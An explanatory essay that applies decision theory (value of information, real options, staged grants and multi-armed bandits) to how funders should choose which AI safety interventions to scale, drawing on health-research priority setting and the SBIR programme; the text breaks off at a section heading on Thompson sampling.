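# Staged funding and the value of information in choosing which AI safety interventions to scale

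## The funding decision and what a result is worth in it

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a choice someone can expect to make with a piece of evidence than without it. Staged funding means paying for a project in instalments and deciding before each one whether to continue, change or stop. Both ideas bear on a problem faced by every large funder of AI safety, the field that works to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The funder has many candidate interventions, little evidence on which of them work, and enough money to scale only some. An intervention is any programme of work meant to make AI safer, such as a training method, a monitoring technique, an evaluation, a policy effort or a course for new researchers.

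In the simplest case, a funder has one budget and two candidate interventions. The funder can choose whichever looks better today and make a scale-up grant, the large sum that takes an intervention to full size. Alternatively, the funder can first make an exploratory grant, a small sum meant mainly to find out whether an intervention deserves the large one. Exploring takes money, staff time and months of calendar time. It is worthwhile only if the result could change which intervention the funder scales, and a lot of good research could not change that choice.

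### How AI safety money moves in late 2026

Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder and the main funder of 80,000 Hours, gave over $400 million in 2025 and plans to spend over $1 billion in 2026.

Funders give out part of the money through open calls, in which they describe the research they want and invite applications. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for technical safety research is a large example, and a single call of this kind can bring in 500 projects. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) is a small one that offered up to $50,000 in credits on the company's model-training service.

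In regranting, a donor gives a budget to individual experts, who grant it on their own judgement. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 a grant. The reasons regrantors post are mostly about the people involved and their past work. Some regrantors fund the same project more than once. Joel Becker gave AI Digest, which builds interactive explainers about AI, $20,000 in July 2025, $20,000 in two parts in October and $32,000 in December. Repeat grants like these are a small-scale form of staged funding, though they may not have been planned that way.

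Government agencies offer another route to funding. At Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), an expert on a fixed term designs a programme, picks its projects and can change or end them. Some grants are very large. Coefficient gave $36 million to the nonprofit Redwood Research in November 2025, and Resolution's $160 million grant is more than four times that size.

Few of these decisions rest on an explicit calculation. According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers in AI safety mostly rely on "personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with your peers" and the outcomes of similar grants. They do sometimes promise more money if a grantee reaches a milestone. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, the prospectus for a platform where donors share paid evaluators and split the cost of grants, acknowledges that there are "very few reliable proxies" for telling good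 grants from bad. At least one AI risk fund does list "information value" among its principles, in *Our grantmaking process*, along with a willingness to back projects that will probably fail but would matter greatly if they succeeded.

The question has become more pressing because much more money may be coming. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which comes to $112 billion at the offering price, and that the company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds 26% of OpenAI, a stake that Olson (2026) put at about $130 billion in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*.

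Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that he expects about $40 billion a year in new American philanthropy from AI wealth. The figure, given before Anthropic's listing, assumes that both Anthropic and OpenAI list, that the new donors spend 10% of their assets each year, and that those assets match an estimate of $370 billion by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, rightly calls it a modelled projection and not a commitment. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and much of the money will go to global health, animal welfare and other causes. Even so, if a tenth went to AI safety, that would be $4 billion a year, compared with 80,000 Hours' best guess of under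 $5 billion for all philanthropic spending on AI safety up to mid-2026.

Good grantmakers are scarcer than money to grant. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told 80,000 Hours that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without the hire, that money would usually go unspent for another year. A $50,000 pilot can take almost as much of a grantmaker's attention as a $5 million grant, so a funder short of staff has particular reason to ask beforehand which funding decisions each pilot could change.

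### Prior, posterior and the value of a result

The prior is the probability that the funder gives to a claim before seeing a result, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. Here the claim is that an intervention works. What connects the two is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often a result appears when the intervention works than when it does not:

likelihood ratio = P(result | works) ÷ P(result | does not work)

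posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio depends on how often useless interventions would pass a pilot, as well as how often working ones would. If nine in ten of each would pass, the ratio is 1 and the funder learns nothing from a pass.

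Valuing a result starts with U(*d*, θ), the benefit of the funder's choice *d* when the true state of the world is θ. Without further evidence, the best choice is the one with the highest average benefit, max over *d* of E[U(*d*, θ)], where E is an average weighted by probability.

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the gain from learning the true state before choosing:

EVPI = E over θ of { max over *d* of U(*d*, θ) } − max over *d* of E[U(*d*, θ)]

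The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the gain from seeing an imperfect result *x*, such as the outcome of a pilot, before choosing:

EVSI = E over *x* of { max over *d* of E[U(*d*, θ) | *x*] } − max over *d* of E[U(*d*, θ)]

The terms differ in the order of the operations, because a funder with evidence can pick the best option for each case, while a funder without it must pick one option for all cases. EVSI can never exceed EVPI, since a pilot can't provide more than perfect information, and it can never fall below zero, since the funder is free to ignore the pilot. Neither formula includes the cost of the evidence, which the funder has to subtract afterwards in the same units.

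Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer worked out this way of valuing evidence in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), and *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* credits them with introducing it. Ronald Howard, an engineer, named the subject in *Information Value Theory* (1966). Claude Shannon's theory of communication had already supplied a measure of information that depends only on probabilities. Howard objected that the value of information to a decision-maker depends just as much on the consequences of a wrong choice.

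### A worked example

Suppose that intervention A is an established training course for researchers. It has a long record, and scaling it is worth 50 for certain, in whatever unit of benefit the funder uses. Intervention B is an untried technique for monitoring AI systems. If B works, scaling it is worth 120. If it does not, scaling it still trains some people and leaves some useful software, and is worth 20. The funder gives B a 25% chance of working, so on average B is worth

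0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 20 = 45

A is worth more, and a funder who has to choose today should scale A.

Suppose the funder could learn for certain whether B works before choosing. In a quarter of cases it does, and the funder scales B for 120. In the other three-quarters, the funder scales A for 50. The average is 0.25 × 120 + 0.75 × 50 = 67.5, which is 17.5 more than the 50 the funder would get without knowing. Perfect information about B is therefore worth 17.5, and no study of B can be worth more than that for this decision.

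Real pilots sometimes give the wrong result. The table compares a strong pilot of B with a weak one, which differ only in how often their result, "works" or "fails", is correct.

| | Strong pilot | Weak pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a "works" reading if B works | 80% | 60% |
| Chance of a "works" reading if B does not work | 20% | 50% |
| Likelihood ratio of a "works" reading | 4 | 1.2 |
| Overall chance of a "works" reading | 35% | 52.5% |
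| Chance that B works, after "works" | 57% | 29% |
| Average worth of B, after "works" | 77.1 | 48.6 |
| Chance that B works, after "fails" | 8% | 21% |
| Average worth of B, after "fails" | 27.7 | 41.1 |
| Value of the pilot | 9.5 | 0 |

With the strong pilot, a "works" reading raises B's expected value to 77.1, well above A's, so the funder switches to B. A "fails" reading leaves A ahead. The average over both readings is 0.35 × 77.1 + 0.65 × 50 = 59.5, a gain of 9.5 over choosing now. This gain is the net effect of the cases in which the funder switches. In 20% of cases, B works and passes the pilot, which gains 70 over A and adds 14 to the average. In 15% of cases, B does not work but passes anyway, which loses 30 relative to A and subtracts 4.5.

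B is worth less than A whether it passes or fails the weak pilot, so the funder scales A either way. The pilot therefore has zero value, even if it is free to run. A funder who felt bound to scale B after a pass would do worse than one who had never commissioned the pilot, because correct passes would add 10.5 and false passes would subtract 11.25, a net loss of 0.75.

How good does a pilot have to be? B overtakes A when its probability of working, *q*, satisfies

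120*q* + 20(1 − *q*) > 50, which gives *q* > 0.3

The prior odds are 1 to 3, and a probability of 0.3 is odds of 3 to 7. To raise the probability above 0.3, a result needs a likelihood ratio above (3/7) ÷ (1/3) = 9/7, or about 1.29. A "works" result has a likelihood ratio of 4 in the strong pilot, well above that threshold, and 1.2 in the weak pilot, just below it.

A result can be interesting and still have no value for the funding decision. The weak pilot moves the probability that B works up to 29% or down to 21%, and researchers might reasonably publish either finding, but the funder would choose A in both cases. A much more careful study that explains in detail how B behaves is also worthless to the decision if no possible result would make B a better choice than A. Before paying for a pilot, a funder can list each possible result and the grant that would follow. If the grant is the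 same for every result, the pilot may still be good science, but it is a poor use of an exploratory grant.

In this example, as in harder cases, information is worth most when the options are close. If A were worth 45 instead of 50, the same as B, perfect information would be worth 18.75, its highest possible value for this B. Even the weak pilot would be worth almost 2, and it has some value whenever the alternative to B is worth between about 41 and 49. A second funder whose alternative is slightly worse than A could therefore use a result that would not change the first funder's decision. This is an argument for publishing pilot results and sharing evaluations between donors. It also means that a calculation for one funder can understate what a pilot is worth to the field.

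The answer also depends heavily on the prior, which in AI safety is largely a matter of judgement. Someone who gives B a 10% chance of working should value the strong pilot at only 0.2, because even a "works" reading barely lifts B above A. At 25% the value is 9.5. At 50% it falls to 5, because the funder would already choose B without the pilot, so the pilot is useful only if its result leads them to reject B. Three sensible people with these different priors could agree on every fact about the pilot and still disagree about whether to pay for it. The arithmetic cannot settle their disagreement, but it does show that the prior is the source.

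### What health-research funders did with the calculation

Funders of health research face much the same problem but have better data. They decide which clinical studies to commission, and a study helps patients only if it could change which treatment they should get. These funders have mostly relied on expert consensus. Minelli and Baio (2015) criticised this approach in *Value of Information* as lacking transparency and open to undue influence from special interest groups.

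Claxton, Ginnelly and colleagues (2004), in *A pilot study on the use of decision theory*, tried the formal alternative inside the Health Technology Assessment programme, which commissions research for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). For each topic they modelled the choice between treatments and put a probability distribution on every uncertain input. They then drew values from those distributions many times to estimate how often the choice that looks best today would turn out wrong, and the expected loss of health from such mistakes, which is the EVPI. They measured health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which one year of full health counts as 1, and valued each QALY at £30,000. Since one study can guide the treatment of many patients, they multiplied the value per patient by the number of patients over ten years.

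One example is their work on manual chest physiotherapy, such as massage, for asthma. An earlier systematic review had found too little evidence to support or refute the treatment and had called for randomised trials, without saying that trials would be worth more in some patients than in others. Claxton and colleagues found that perfect information was worth £14.5 million for children treated in the community and nothing for adults. Massage for adults cost about £202,000 for each QALY gained, so far above the £30,000 limit that better evidence had practically no chance of changing the decision. Perfect information was also worth nothing for adults with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, another lung condition. Like the funder with the weak pilot, doctors are unsure how well the treatment works for these adults, but the uncertainty does not affect the choice. The zero depends on the funder's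 limit, though, and at £50,000 per QALY, perfect information about adults with asthma would be worth about £1 million.

The analysis also had implications for study design. Nearly all of the £14.5 million came from uncertainty about the effect of massage on children's lung function. Almost none came from spinal manipulation, which Claxton and colleagues advised leaving out of any trial. On another topic, antibiotics to prevent repeated urinary infections in children, they found hardly any doubt that long-term treatment was better than intermittent treatment, but it was unclear which drug to use. For three-year-old girls without reflux (a backward flow of urine towards the kidneys), cotrimoxazole had a 46% chance of being the most cost-effective drug and trimethoprim 45%. Because the two drugs were so close and the group of patients was large, perfect information was worth £2.24 million for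 these girls, out of £4.6 million for all eight groups studied. For boys of the same age the figures were below £50,000, less than most trials cost.

The value of further research also depended on follow-up time. The existing trials measured effects over the first six months. For the three-year-old girls, knowing the effect between six months and three years was worth £1.77 million, compared with £0.6 million for knowing more about the first six months. More trials of the usual length were therefore unlikely to repay their cost, even though they would have been easier to run.

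All of these figures are upper limits on what a study could be worth. Claxton and colleagues used EVPI to rule out studies that would cost more than perfect information would be worth. A study that costs less might be worth commissioning, but to find out, a funder would have to calculate the EVSI of that particular design, which the pilot did not do.

Several things limited its use. Each topic took about six weeks of full-time work, spread over ten to twelve weeks, and the programme prepared summaries of 45 topics a year. Covering them all would have taken about 270 weeks of skilled work a year, and the country was short of analysts who could do it. The panels that set priorities were divided about the models. On one panel, six of the ten members gave them the lowest possible score for their contribution to the decision. Yet the programme's own lecturers reported that the work had helped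 to change that panel's decision, perhaps only because it forced people to re-examine the research question. Panel members also worried, with good reason, about precise-looking numbers built on weak trials. Finally, the method assumes that doctors will follow the evidence once they have it, so it omits the separate cost of changing what they do.

The method has since spread, but it has not replaced expert judgement. *Quantitative benefit–harm assessment for setting research priorities* reports growing interest at large funders, including the US National Institutes of Health, but judges that subjective methods are probably still the most common. *Integrating value of research into NCI Clinical Trials Cooperative Group research review* describes a pilot that added such estimates to the review of proposals for American cancer trials. *The use of early decision modelling and value of information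 analysis* (Hall, Smith and colleagues, 2015) is closer still to the choice between an exploratory grant and a scale-up grant. It tested whether a model using data from the preliminary phase of the OPTIMA trial could inform decisions about whether to go on to the main trial and how to design it.

AI safety funders are less able to do any of this. They have no common unit like the QALY and seldom have a randomised trial to start from, so a full model of each candidate would mostly put precise numbers on guesses. The parts of the health work that transfer best take less than six weeks. A funder can leave out the options that wouldn't be worth scaling whatever the result, compare the leading candidates directly, and measure the outcome on which the choice depends, even when a different one is quicker to observe.

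### Four views of what to do

Funders who accept the arithmetic can still act on it in very different ways. Some would pay in stages and keep the right to stop. They treat an exploratory grant as the price of a real option, which is the right, but not the duty, to invest later once more is known. Others would spread money over many interventions and keep moving it towards whichever are doing well, as in the bandit problem in mathematics, where a gambler divides tries among slot machines with unknown payouts and learns from each try. A third group would appoint a good programme manager, an expert with the power to choose, redirect and end projects, and trust that person's judgement over any fixed test. A fourth would commit large sums early to the people or ideas that look best, because they think funders learn little from small grants and strong teams need security.

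The disagreement is mostly about the assumptions behind the example of A and B. In the example, the strong pilot had a likelihood ratio of 4, but nobody knows how often a small, short grant in AI safety produces evidence that good, or how large the grant would have to be. A and B were also measured on the same scale, whereas real projects usually choose their own measures. A pilot of B counted as evidence about B at full size, but a technique that works on a small model or with a hand-picked team may not work at full size. Finally, the example assumed that the funder would follow the result. Staging loses much of its value if funders seldom stop a project once they have started it. But if they stop projects readily, researchers may avoid risky work or leave for steadier jobs.

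The example also ignored the benefit lost by waiting. The strong pilot raises the expected benefit from 50 to 59.5. If the delay would reduce the benefit of whichever intervention the funder scales by more than about 16%, the funder does better to skip the pilot and scale A today. People who expect very powerful AI within a few years tend to think delay would reduce the benefit by at least that much. Those who expect a longer wait can justify more pilots, even if they agree with the others about everything else.

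## The case for paying in stages and keeping the right to stop

In the example of A and B, a slow pilot would delay a good alternative, but often the funder has no good alternative. Many AI safety proposals look too doubtful to fund in full, so a funder who weighs the whole project against its whole cost will reject them. People who favour staged funding think the funder should instead consider the first stage alone. Paying for that stage buys the work done in it and a real option, which is the right to fund the rest later without any obligation to do so. The first stage is worth funding if the work and the option together are worth more than it costs.

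### Why a losing project can be worth starting

Suppose that a pilot costs 1 and scaling costs 10. The project has a 20% chance of a payoff of 40 and otherwise pays nothing. A funder who commits to all of it at the start can expect

0.2 × 40 − (1 + 10) = −3

If the pilot reveals whether the project will pay off, and the funder scales it only if it will, the expected value becomes

0.2 × (40 − 10) − 1 = +5

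The project is no better than before, but the funder saves 8 on average by not paying 10 to scale it in the 80% of cases where scaling would achieve nothing.

Four times in five, this funder pays for a pilot and doesn't go on to scale the intervention. Weitzman, Newey and Rabin use a similar two-stage example in *Sequential R&D strategy for synfuels* and warn against treating such money as wasted, because the chance of stopping early made the project worth starting.

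The option to stop is worth more when outcomes vary widely. A project certain to return 8 is not worth funding at a cost of 11. A project with a 10% chance of returning 80, and otherwise nothing, has the same average return. But if a pilot costing 1 reveals the outcome before the remaining 10 is spent, the project is worth 6 on average, after costs. Staged funding suits projects with a small chance of a large return, provided the pilot can identify which ones will succeed.

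Real pilots make mistakes. With the strong pilot from the earlier example, which is right 80% of the time, this project would be worth 2.2. With the weak one, the funder would lose the 1 spent on the pilot, because even after a pass the project would have only a 23% chance of success, below the 25% needed for scaling to break even. The funder also has to use the right to stop, as ARIA did when it cancelled a planned second phase. A funder who scales half of the failures anyway can expect only +1.

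Delay does less damage here than in the choice between A and B. The funder would not support this project at all without staging, so staging is worthwhile as long as the payoff doesn't fall from 40 to below 15 during the pilot. A more promising project leaves less room for delay. With a 50% chance of success, the project is worth +9 if funded whole and +14 if funded in stages, but staging loses its advantage if waiting for the pilot's result cuts the payoff by more than a quarter. If the project needs the first stage anyway, the only delay staging adds is the pause while the funder decides.

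### How long to keep paying

Most research becomes clearer gradually, and a funder can review it more than once. Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out when to stop. In their model, the funder pays for a fixed series of stages one at a time and receives a benefit only if the project completes them all. At any point, μ is the expected benefit on completion, σ is the standard deviation of that benefit (a measure of how uncertain it is), and *C* is the expected cost of finishing. Each stage moves μ up or down and reduces σ.

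The model assumes that the benefit follows a normal distribution, that σ falls in proportion to the remaining cost and that the funder can stop at any moment. The funder should then continue if

*C* ≤ E[*Y* | *Y* ≥ μ], where *Y* ~ N(0, σ²)

*Y* is a normally distributed quantity with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the right-hand side is its average over all values of μ or more. Weitzman and a different pair of co-authors, who applied the formula to fuel policy, admitted that it has no simple intuitive explanation. Its behaviour is easier to follow. For a project that would cost another 10 to finish, the rule gives these cut-offs:

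| Standard deviation of the benefit | Lowest expected benefit at which to continue |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |
| 12.5 | 0 |
| 20 | −10.4 |

With no uncertainty, the funder should continue only if the project's benefit at least covers its remaining cost. With a standard deviation of 10, the funder should continue even if the expected benefit is only 3. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, it can be right to continue a project whose expected benefit is negative even before subtracting costs. A new safety technique could have a negative benefit if it worked less well than the one it replaced. In the model, nobody suffers that loss, because the funder would stop before the project was finished.

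The rule becomes stricter as a project spends its money, because less uncertainty remains and the cut-off rises towards zero. A project with a negative expected benefit therefore needs better-than-expected results to keep its funding, and funders should eventually stop it if results only match expectations. Grant reports often describe steady progress, which is a good reason to renew a project that already looked worthwhile but a poor reason to renew one whose expected benefit is still negative.

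The σ in the formula also covers only the uncertainty that the project itself will remove. For example, a funder may be very unsure whether a monitoring technique would work on AI systems far more capable than today's. If no stage of the project would help answer that question, this uncertainty doesn't strengthen the case for starting. Without this restriction, a funder could justify almost any project by citing uncertainty that the project wouldn't remove.

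When the stages of a project can be done in any order, Roberts and Weitzman would start with those that remove the most uncertainty per unit of cost. Aircraft designers do this when they test small models in a wind tunnel, which answers many questions about a design for a small part of its budget. An exploratory grant for a safety technique should likewise begin with the cheapest test that could show that the technique doesn't work, even if the team would rather start by building a polished tool.

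The same mathematics covers a choice between two projects, such as a coal and a nuclear power station, when research only informs the choice and the funder can choose at any time. If the two look equally good, the funder should always do more research, whatever it costs. That result assumes the funder can buy research in tiny amounts, but real pilots have a minimum size, and even the smallest can cost more than a better choice would be worth. The model also assumes that the funder knows in advance how much uncertainty each stage will remove. Roberts and Weitzman leave out sudden breakthroughs, which are common enough in AI research that the model's exact cut-offs are a rough guide at best.

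Weitzman and colleagues used the rule to assess whether the American government should subsidise liquid fuel made from coal. Politicians were debating a crash programme to build a large industry by 1990. The economists instead considered spending up to $10 billion on three to five full-sized plants, with the right to stop. From published remarks and conversations with energy specialists, they estimated that this would remove uncertainty of about $10 a barrel in the fuel's eventual cost. On those figures, the staged programme was worth starting even if coal fuel looked likely to cost $11 a barrel more than oil.

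The estimated gap in 1980 was $14 ($44 against $30). If it was going to stay there, the government should have spent nothing. But if the cost of the coal rose in line with oil prices and the other costs did not, growth in the real oil price of more than 1.5% a year would bring the gap within the limit. Weitzman and colleagues favoured proceeding, then dropping the programme if the prospects had not improved after some time. Their conclusion depended heavily on an oil price forecast, though their method did identify that forecast as the one that mattered.

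They also suspected that three or four chances to stop would be nearly as good as continuous review. When the only decision came after the full $10 billion had been spent, the extra cost per barrel that the programme could justify fell by more than half in every case they tried. By this reasoning, a three-year grant with one review at the end has little of the value of staging, even if the funder pays it in quarterly instalments.

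### When it is better to wait

Option theory can also favour waiting. In *Investment under Uncertainty*, Dixit and Pindyck gave the first detailed account of a theory based on the facts that most investment is irreversible and that the uncertainty around it continues. A firm that makes an irreversible investment today, when it could have postponed it, gives up the valuable option to wait.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, illustrates this with a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now. Next year the price will either rise to $150 or fall to $50, with equal probability, and then stay there. At 10% interest, building now is worth $300, so the textbook rule is to build. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm would do better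 to build at once, because the revenue lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit.

The widget maker learns next year's price whether or not it builds, but the funder in the pilot example has to pay to learn anything. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* (Pindyck, 1992) finds that these two situations call for opposite policies. "Technical uncertainty" is doubt about how much time, effort and material a project will take, and only doing the work resolves it. Suppose a first phase costs $1 and has a 50% chance of finishing the job. Otherwise, the job needs another $4. Success is worth $2.80. A firm that commits to finishing spends $3 on average, for an expected loss of $0.20. A firm that stops if the first phase doesn't finish the job has an expected gain of $0.40. Waiting doesn't help, because the firm learns nothing until it starts.

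Technical uncertainty can justify starting a project that looks like a loss. Costs can also change for reasons outside the project, such as wages, prices and regulation, and this kind of uncertainty can justify postponing a project that looks profitable. Suppose a project worth $3.20 costs $3 today and will cost either $2 or $4 next year, with equal probability. Investing now gains $0.20. Waiting, and investing only if the cost falls, gains $0.60 on average.

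AI safety work faces both kinds, in different proportions:

| Intervention | What a funder learns only by paying | What a funder learns by waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | Whether it makes current models safer | Whether developers build later models in a way that it still suits |
| Monitoring technique | How much bad behaviour it catches, and how many false alarms it raises | What future models can do to evade it |
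| Evaluation | Whether the test measures what it is meant to measure | Whether companies and regulators want to use it |
| Policy effort | Whether the team can draft workable rules and get a hearing | Who wins elections, and which incidents change opinion |
| Course for researchers | Whether it attracts able people and improves their work | Which employers are hiring when they finish |

Developments outside a funder's own pilots can make a large difference. Alexander Berger wrote in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that by early 2025, better AI models were making experimental safety research more tractable, and that the main obstacles had become shortages of money and people rather than a lack of useful research directions. Coefficient raised its spending on technical safety from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. The models had improved without Coefficient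 needing to fund a pilot. A donor who had held back money for experiments in 2024 could probably have bought more with it a year later.

That is a weak argument for waiting in general. Pindyck points out that the option to wait matters less when delay is costly or little time is left, and both conditions apply if powerful AI is near. Waiting a year also loses what the field would have learned by spending, which includes most of the middle column of the table. Holding back a scale-up grant makes most sense when outside news is due soon, such as when a vote in a few months will decide whether a policy project has any prospects. It makes much less sense for an untried monitoring technique.

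### What staged grants have achieved

The American government has run a large staged scheme, the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR), since 1982. Firms compete for a Phase 1 award, usually of about $150,000, and nine months later the winners can apply for a Phase 2 award of $1 million. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, measured the effect of these grants at the Department of Energy. Officials there rank the applicants in each competition, and the number of winners does not depend on the ranking process. Firms just above and just below the cutoff for winning should be much alike, so later differences between them are probably due to the award. The data covered two large offices from 1995 to 2013, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

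Phase 1 had large effects. Howell's earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (2014), found that an award raised a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital from 10% to 19%. Winners also had more patents and higher revenue, and the benefit was greatest for firms short of money. Phase 2 awards were several times larger but had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in citation-weighted patents. Howell's later NBER summary, *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, gives a likely reason. Almost 40% of Phase 1 winners never applied for Phase 2, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. Phase 2's rules excluded firms that had changed their business strategy or were majority-owned by investors.

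These results are good evidence for small early grants but much weaker evidence for staging. Howell compared firms that won money with firms that did not, whereas measuring the value of the right to stop would require comparing firms paid in stages with similar firms paid in full at the start. Phase 2 also didn't work as a scale-up grant is supposed to, because many of the most promising firms had gone elsewhere and private investors were already funding the scale-up. The rule against changing strategy suited a staged scheme especially badly, since a firm that learns something from its first grant may well need to change its plans.

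Early grants can also fail when the funder specifies the work too tightly. In 2018, the US Air Force began running open SBIR competitions, in which firms could propose anything they thought it might need, alongside its conventional competitions on narrow topics. According to Howell's summary, winning an open competition increased a firm's chances of selling its technology to the military and of raising venture capital, while winning a conventional one had no measurable effect on either. Part of the difference came from open competitions attracting newer firms, but open competitions also had larger effects than conventional ones among firms that applied to both.

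At least for small firms, early grants help because of the money, rather than because other investors take them as a sign of expert approval. Howell found that such a signal was unlikely to explain the effect of grants at the Department of Energy. Santoleri et al. tested this more directly in a two-stage European scheme that resembles SBIR. Some applicants there received a "quality stamp" without any money, and their performance did not improve.

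The US Agency for International Development came closer to pure staging with Development Innovation Ventures, a fund for new ideas in poor countries that paid in tiers and asked for stronger evidence before each larger grant. The economist Michael Kremer and colleagues estimated the fund's social return by comparing the benefits of a few widely adopted innovations with the cost of the whole portfolio. That is a sensible way to judge a fund that expects most projects to fail. But the return reflects the quality of the applicants, the skill of the staff and the effect of the money as well as the tiers. A fund that picked equally good projects and paid them everything at once might have done as well.

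### First grants in AI safety

AI safety funders have often started small. In 2019 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, gave $250,000 to a side project run by students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The project later became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. The programme had five fellows in its first cohort and no permanent full-time staff. Coefficient Giving says MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger cites this example to argue that early bets compound.

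The first funding for what became Timaeus, a research group, was closer to a strictly exploratory grant. In late 2023 four Manifund regrantors gave a total of $143,200 to Jesse Hoogland and colleagues to explore developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a neural network as it trains. According to Richardson, in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, the grant would succeed if it showed whether the approach was worth pursuing, even without important research findings. The team later founded Timaeus, published several papers and raised $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson, who works for Manifund, concludes that the approach has proved worthwhile but admits to being poorly placed to judge its chances.

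The AI Risk Mitigation Fund includes information value among its principles. *Our grantmaking process* gives the example of Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI safety. Other funders doubted the value of this kind of public communication, but members of the fund's team, then working through the Long-Term Future Fund, were the first to support the videos, partly to learn whether they could work. They have kept funding Miles since, and consider the first grant one of their better ones.

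All three grants may have been excellent decisions, but none of the stories shows that the first grant helped the funder tell a good bet from a bad one, because each is about a project that did well. Suppose a funder makes 20 first grants, five of them to projects that will flourish. If the funder reads the early results well, it stops 13 of the 15 weak projects and saves a lot of money. If it learns nothing, it renews all 20. Either way it ends up with the same five success stories, so an outsider would need to know what happened to the other 15 projects to tell the two cases apart.

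The history of MATS could also support patience with promising people, at least as well as it supports a test after the first $250,000. Berger says that many of Coefficient's best grantees did not look impressive at first, and a strict funder might have stopped some of them if their early results were also unremarkable. MATS's first cohort of five is little evidence either way, and the programme's present size owes a lot to later grants and to the growth of the whole field.

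Richardson thinks Timaeus would probably have found other money without the grant, which leaves a gain of several months and some financial security. Those months may have been worth $143,200, but speed is a separate benefit from the value of information. Hoogland believes the public grant gave the work credibility with other funders. That is plausible for a new research group, even though quality stamps did nothing for European firms. The first grant may therefore have influenced the second funder, so the later $500,000 is not an independent check on the regrantors' judgement.

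Better evidence would come from a funder that set out its stages beforehand and then published every outcome. Coefficient Giving has set out stages for its global health funding. In September 2026 it invited proposals for new grantmaking funds, offering $200,000 to $10 million for up to 24 months of early work, and $10 million to $50 million or more for funds that are ready to grow. It expects to make at least ten of the early grants. These carry no promise of further money, and Coefficient Giving warns that winding a fund down will sometimes make more sense than continuing it.

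## The case for shifting money towards whatever is working

A funder who makes ten early grants has to compare the projects as well as judge each one, because they compete for the same later money. A project with decent results can still lose out to one with better results. Funders who favour shifting money as results arrive would build their whole approach around that competition. They draw on the mathematics of the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines.

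### Arms, rewards and regret

In a bandit problem, each option is an arm, and each pull of an arm yields a random reward from a distribution that the player does not know. For a funder, an arm is an intervention, a pull is a grant of some standard size, and the reward is the good that the grant does. The player wants to find the best arm and also to collect as much reward as possible along the way. The usual measure of failure, as Kuleshov and Precup (2014) explain in *Algorithms for the multi-armed bandit problem*, is regret:

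regret after *n* pulls = *n* × (average reward of the best arm) − (sum of the average rewards of the arms pulled)

If the best intervention does 10 units of good per grant and another does 6, every grant to the weaker one adds 4 to regret. A funder who always split grants equally between the two would add an average of 2 per grant. Under the best rules for choosing between them, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of grants, so ten thousand grants produce about twice as much regret as a hundred.

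### The Gittins index

For decades the exact solution seemed out of reach because the amount of calculation grew so quickly with the number of arms. Gittins and Jones solved the problem in 1974 by giving each arm a score that depends only on its own record. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) sets out the method for arms that either succeed or fail at each try.

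The funder starts with a prior for each project's success rate and counts its successes and failures. Next, the funder imagines an alternative project with a known success rate *p*, and finds the *p* at which it would be equally good to use the known project forever or to try the uncertain one first, with the right to switch. That *p* is the uncertain project's Gittins index. The funder backs the project with the highest index, updates its record, and repeats. In symbols,

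index = max over τ of E[*R*₀ + *dR*₁ + … + *d*^(τ−1)*R*_(τ−1)] ÷ E[1 + *d* + … + *d*^(τ−1)]

Here *R* is the reward from each try, τ is when the funder stops, which can depend on the results so far, and *d* is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less.

Because the funder can stop funding a project that does badly, an uncertain project is worth more than its expected success rate. Villar and colleagues calculated the index with *d* at 0.99 and a prior that treats every success rate as equally likely. An untried project has an expected success rate of 0.5 and an index of 0.87. A project with five successes and five failures has the same expected rate but an index of only 0.65. A project with one success and two failures has an expected rate of 0.4 and an index of 0.67, so the funder should try it again before returning to the one with five of each.

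The index rule gives the highest possible total reward under strict conditions. The funder must work on one project at a time, learn each result before making the next choice, and discount at a constant rate over an unlimited future. The projects must be independent, and a project must not change while it receives no money.

The theorem no longer holds when the number of tries is fixed, because learning becomes less valuable as the end approaches. Villar and colleagues also calculated a modified index for that case. With 80 tries left, the project with one success in three still ranks above the one with five in ten, but with 40 left it ranks just below. On the last try, only the expected success rate matters.

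### Thompson sampling

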